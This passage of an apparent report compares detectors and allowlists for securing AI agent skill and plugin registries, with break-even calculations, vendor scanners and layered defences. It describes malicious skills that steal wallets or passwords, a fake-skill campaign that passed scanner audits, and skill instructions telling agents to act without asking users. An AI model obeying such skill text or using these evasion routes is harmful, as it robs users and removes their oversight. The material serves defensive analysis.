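*SkillScreen* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tests a small language model trained to score a skill's text, and shows how false alarms rise with a stricter threshold. On kinds of attack it had not seen in training, the model caught 95.6% of malicious skills while flagging 3.3% of harmless ones. Catching 99% meant flagging 22.6% of harmless ones. At 0.16% prevalence, the stricter setting is worth its extra false alarms once *L*/*V* passes about 3,500, while the list beats the stricter setting only above 50,000. Between those figures, a registry would do better to tighten its detector than to switch to a list. The detector did much worse on skills from unfamiliar sources, where catching 99% of malicious skills meant flagging 50.5% of harmless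 ones.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts every harmless component as equally valuable, but some are much more popular than others. In June 2026, the top 10% of ClawHub's skills accounted for 47% of downloads, according to Xiong and Zhang. If a list contained exactly those skills, and downloads measured value, *a* would be 47% and the break-even would fall to about 12,000 for Sentry and 420 for VirusTotal. The bottom half of the registry had 19% of downloads, so a short list would exclude many skills that people use. Popularity also raises the possible loss, because a hijacked skill with many users does more damage.

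Attackers also adapt to whichever system a registry chooses. They can test new skills against a public scanner, which lowers *r*, or steal the accounts of listed providers, which raises *m*. The benchmark figures are therefore a starting point, and a registry would need to keep measuring *r* and *m*.

The calculation covers only components already submitted, but a list may also discourage people from writing new ones, as in the example of the 10,000 hobbyists. If every harmless component the list excluded would have led to another of equal value, the loss from excluding it would double, and so would every break-even figure in the table.

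### A hobbyist, a company and an agent with a bank account

The values in these three cases are invented, but they show which facts matter most.

For a hobbyist's agent, the earlier figures of $10 of benefit from a harmless skill and $2,000 of damage from a malicious one give an *L*/*V* of 200. In quiet periods, this is below every figure in the table, so an open registry, even with no detector, is better than a list that admits only 5% of harmless skills. When a campaign raises the prevalence of malicious skills to 12%, the list does better than an open registry screened by VirusTotal but worse than one screened by Sentry.

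Cryptocurrency can change whether a list or a detector does better. Guo and colleagues found that 247 of the 703 real malicious skills in their collection (35%) targeted wallets or related secrets. If a hobbyist keeps $20,000 in a wallet that the agent can reach, *L*/*V* could be 2,000. The list then does better if VirusTotal's recall is 21.6% and worse if it is 87.9%. Moving the wallet to another device would bring *L*/*V* back to 200, and the hobbyist wouldn't have to give up any skills.

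**A company's coding agents.** A good component might save $1,000 of staff time, while a stolen cloud password might cost $2 million, so the ratio is again 2,000. But the company knows what its programmers need, so its list could cover perhaps 90% of the harmless components they would use. The list would then do better than VirusTotal at any ratio above about 80. It would do better than Sentry at any ratio, because Sentry would block more than twice as many useful components as the list would. A company's list does well mainly because it excludes so little that employees want.

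Companies also need to know whether they have authorised an agent, which is separate from whether it is malicious. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) compares an agent with an ordinary program that runs the same script and makes the same pattern of connections, but to a different remote service. A detector that uses only behaviour must flag both or neither, so the company has to supply a list of approved tools.

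Suppose a component is worth $100 to a business whose agent can pay from an account holding $5 million. The ratio of possible loss to value is 50,000, high enough for the list to do better than even Sentry. If the bank limits the agent to $5,000 in total, the ratio falls to 50, and an open registry does better in quiet periods. The bank or wallet has to enforce the limit, because a component that steals the account's password can spend the money without the agent.

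Human approval suits large payments, and OpenAI advises plugin developers to require it for irreversible operations. It doesn't work well for the tiny payments that agents make to online services. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) looked at the prices of 1,647 such operations and found medians between half a cent and two cents in all eight categories. Adding more automatic checks creates another problem. Seven detectors, each set to raise false alarms 10% of the time, together sent 47% of cases to review. If their mistakes were unrelated, the expected figure would be

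1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%

*Agentic Commerce Bench* therefore sets one limit on false alarms for the whole system.

Some plugin stores for trading agents already use lists. The cryptocurrency exchange OKX promises in *Your agent's next onchain plugin is one command away* that it reviews every plugin, including those by independent developers, before listing it.

### Systems that use both

A registry can give listed components full permissions and run unlisted ones under strict limits if they pass a detector. Suppose the limits cut the loss from a malicious component by 90% and the value of a harmless one by 20%. If everything on the list would also have passed the detector, admitting the unlisted components is worthwhile up to

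0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8

times the original break-even. With VirusTotal, that raises the limit from 760 to about 6,000. The combination gives newcomers a way in without trusting them as much as established providers.

Most systems in use in late 2026 combine two of these elements. ClawHub still allows open publishing, but it shows each skill's owner and source. According to OpenClaw, it also labels skills "Pass", "Review", "Warn" or "Malicious". The skills.sh directory, which listed more than 1.3 million skills in October, publishes reports from three scanners. Anthropic's connector directory combines this kind of screening with a list, through its "Verified" and "Community" tiers.

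Companies can also use scanners to maintain their own lists. The skills registry sold by the security company JFrog scans each skill before anyone can install it. Administrators can then block malicious skills, block suspicious ones above a chosen threshold, or write an allowlist by hand, according to JFrog's *Manage Skill Policies*. The feature is in preview, and its policies block nothing until an administrator turns on enforcement. Posit, which makes data-science software, offers a simpler option, an internal repository of approved plugins for agents such as Claude Code, according to *NEW support for distributing AI Agent Plugins in Package Manager*.

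Some products restrict components they have already approved. For example, the small interfaces that OpenAI's plugins display inside ChatGPT run in an isolated frame that can't read the user's clipboard and can load content only from permitted addresses. These restrictions protect the user's browser, but they don't limit what the plugin's server does with the data it receives.

### Anthropic's scanner and DeepSeek's store

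Anthropic scans skills and plugins only for customers on its Enterprise plans. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* confirms this limit and explains that Claude reads each third-party skill or plugin when somebody uploads or edits it. Most scans take a minute or two and have three possible results:

- "Pass" lets the component install normally.
- "Warn" requires the user to acknowledge a caution first.
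- "Fail" blocks the component unless somebody with the right permission selects "Allow anyway".

An exception covers only one version, and Anthropic scans the next one. The administrator can therefore add versions to an allowlist one at a time, reviewing each after the scanner has checked it.

The scanner doesn't check MCP servers, skills that arrive through them, or anything a company installed before switching scanning on. Organisations can't use it if they hold their own encryption keys, have Anthropic keep none of their data, or use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy rules. These probably include many of the organisations with the most to lose. Anthropic's page gives no recall or false-positive rate, so a company can't use the break-even rule to decide how far to rely on the scanner.

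Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) objects that companies on the cheaper Team plan can use the add-ons but don't get the scanner. Enterprise plans start at 20 seats, so a ten-person company would have to pay for twice as many seats as it has employees. By contrast, Microsoft scans every extension in its marketplace for the VS Code editor and removes malicious ones from users' machines for free.

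The criticism seems fair. Small companies are the least able to review skills themselves, and Etteib and colleagues showed that scanning can be very cheap, though Anthropic's scan may well cost more. These companies do have some other protection, because Claude Code lets administrators stop skills from running shell commands and limit which plugin marketplaces employees use.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has not yet built its official plugin store. Its Harness agent had 1.54 million daily users through DeepSeek's own API on 4 November and about 35,000 third-party plugins, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million* (2026). About 60% of active users had made or installed at least one plugin. DeepSeek plans to improve plugin security and to support plugin authors with free tokens, technical exchanges and recommendations.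 凤凰网's *DeepSeek Harness日活达154万，第三方插件增至3.5万个* (2026) reported that the support scheme was still gathering interest in early November.

DeepSeek's store may not work as an allowlist, because Harness already has an experimental "Discover" tab where users can add third-party indexes and install plugins from them, according to 智东西's *DeepSeek Harness不可错过的12款神器！还有崔添翼推荐的* (2026). If DeepSeek keeps that feature, its store will be a recommended source among several. Which plugins the store admits also matters more than in many plugin stores, because third-party plugins can replace Harness's built-in functions. For now, DeepSeek's *Safe Use Policy* advises users to install only reviewed plugins from trusted sources, run Harness in a container or virtual machine with limited privileges, and require human approval for significant changes.

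### What each layer catches

| Layer | Catches | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scan before listing | Known malware and visibly harmful instructions | Content that changes later, or an attack that looks like part of the job |
| Allowlist | Unknown publishers and clones from new accounts | A listed provider whose account somebody has stolen |
| Pinned version | A harmful update | Changes on a remote server or linked page |
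| Permissions | Access to blocked files, sites and accounts | Misuse of access that the job requires |
| Monitoring during use | Harm that appears only when a component runs | Harm done before anyone responds to the alert |
| Human approval | A harmful action that the user recognises | Actions that users approve without reading or never see |

Several layers protect much better if they fail for different reasons. Three scanners that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1% if their mistakes were unrelated, but 10% if they all missed the same attacks.

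Scanners differ in what they report. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Threat?*, compared four scanners on 386 marketplace skills, counting each kind of threat once per skill. About 80% of the findings were each reported by only one scanner. The best pair reported 91.5% of all findings, and the best three reported all of them. These figures overstate the benefit of a second scanner, because the team didn't check whether the findings were correct and scanners sometimes labelled the same command differently.

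Agreement among scanners that a skill is safe is weaker evidence than it looks. Xiong and Zhang had experts examine a sample of older ClawHub skills, and the experts thought about 24% of those that no scanner had flagged still needed human review. ClawHub's own audit builds on the other scanners' results, so it isn't an independent check.

An attack that AIR Security reported on 26 November got past several safeguards. Fake "improved" versions of popular skills contained a genuine, correctly signed updater for the text editor Notepad++, which loaded a malicious file from the same folder. One of these skills was still on skills.sh with three audits marked "PASS", according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). The attacker had also used a stolen GitHub token to add the malware to 20 real developers' repositories, so an allowlist that included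 those developers would have let the malware through. Pinning would have protected people who had approved an earlier version, and a sandbox could have limited the damage for everyone else.

A scanner's mistake can also weaken human approval. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) tested whether scanners detect instructions that loosen a user's oversight of an agent. Cisco's scanner, run without a language model, flagged only 1.6% of them. In most of the tests, 23% to 29% of the scanners' flags were on instructions that tightened oversight. If an agent follows a skill's instruction to proceed without asking, the user never sees an approval request. The software that controls the agent's tools therefore has to enforce approval, regardless of the skill's text.

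Adding a layer to remove false alarms can also reduce recall. In tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 rarely flagged harmless skills, but it caught only about 43% of malicious skills from unfamiliar sources. A system that used GPT-5.5 to recheck the skills flagged by the researchers' own detector, and blocked only those that both flagged, could therefore catch at most about 43% of those malicious skills.

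Monitoring a component while it runs provides evidence that isn't in its files. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested this on 1,871 sessions with tampered MCP servers, 731 of which had a confirmed harmful effect. A Cisco scanner that read only the servers' descriptions caught 15.9% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flagged 16.3% of the others. A classifier that used evidence from the sessions caught 92.2% and wrongly flagged 3.8%. But if only 0.16% of sessions were harmful, about 4% of the classifier's alerts would be correct. A company could use such alerts to pause an agent automatically while another check ran, but it would need a more precise signal before banning the provider.
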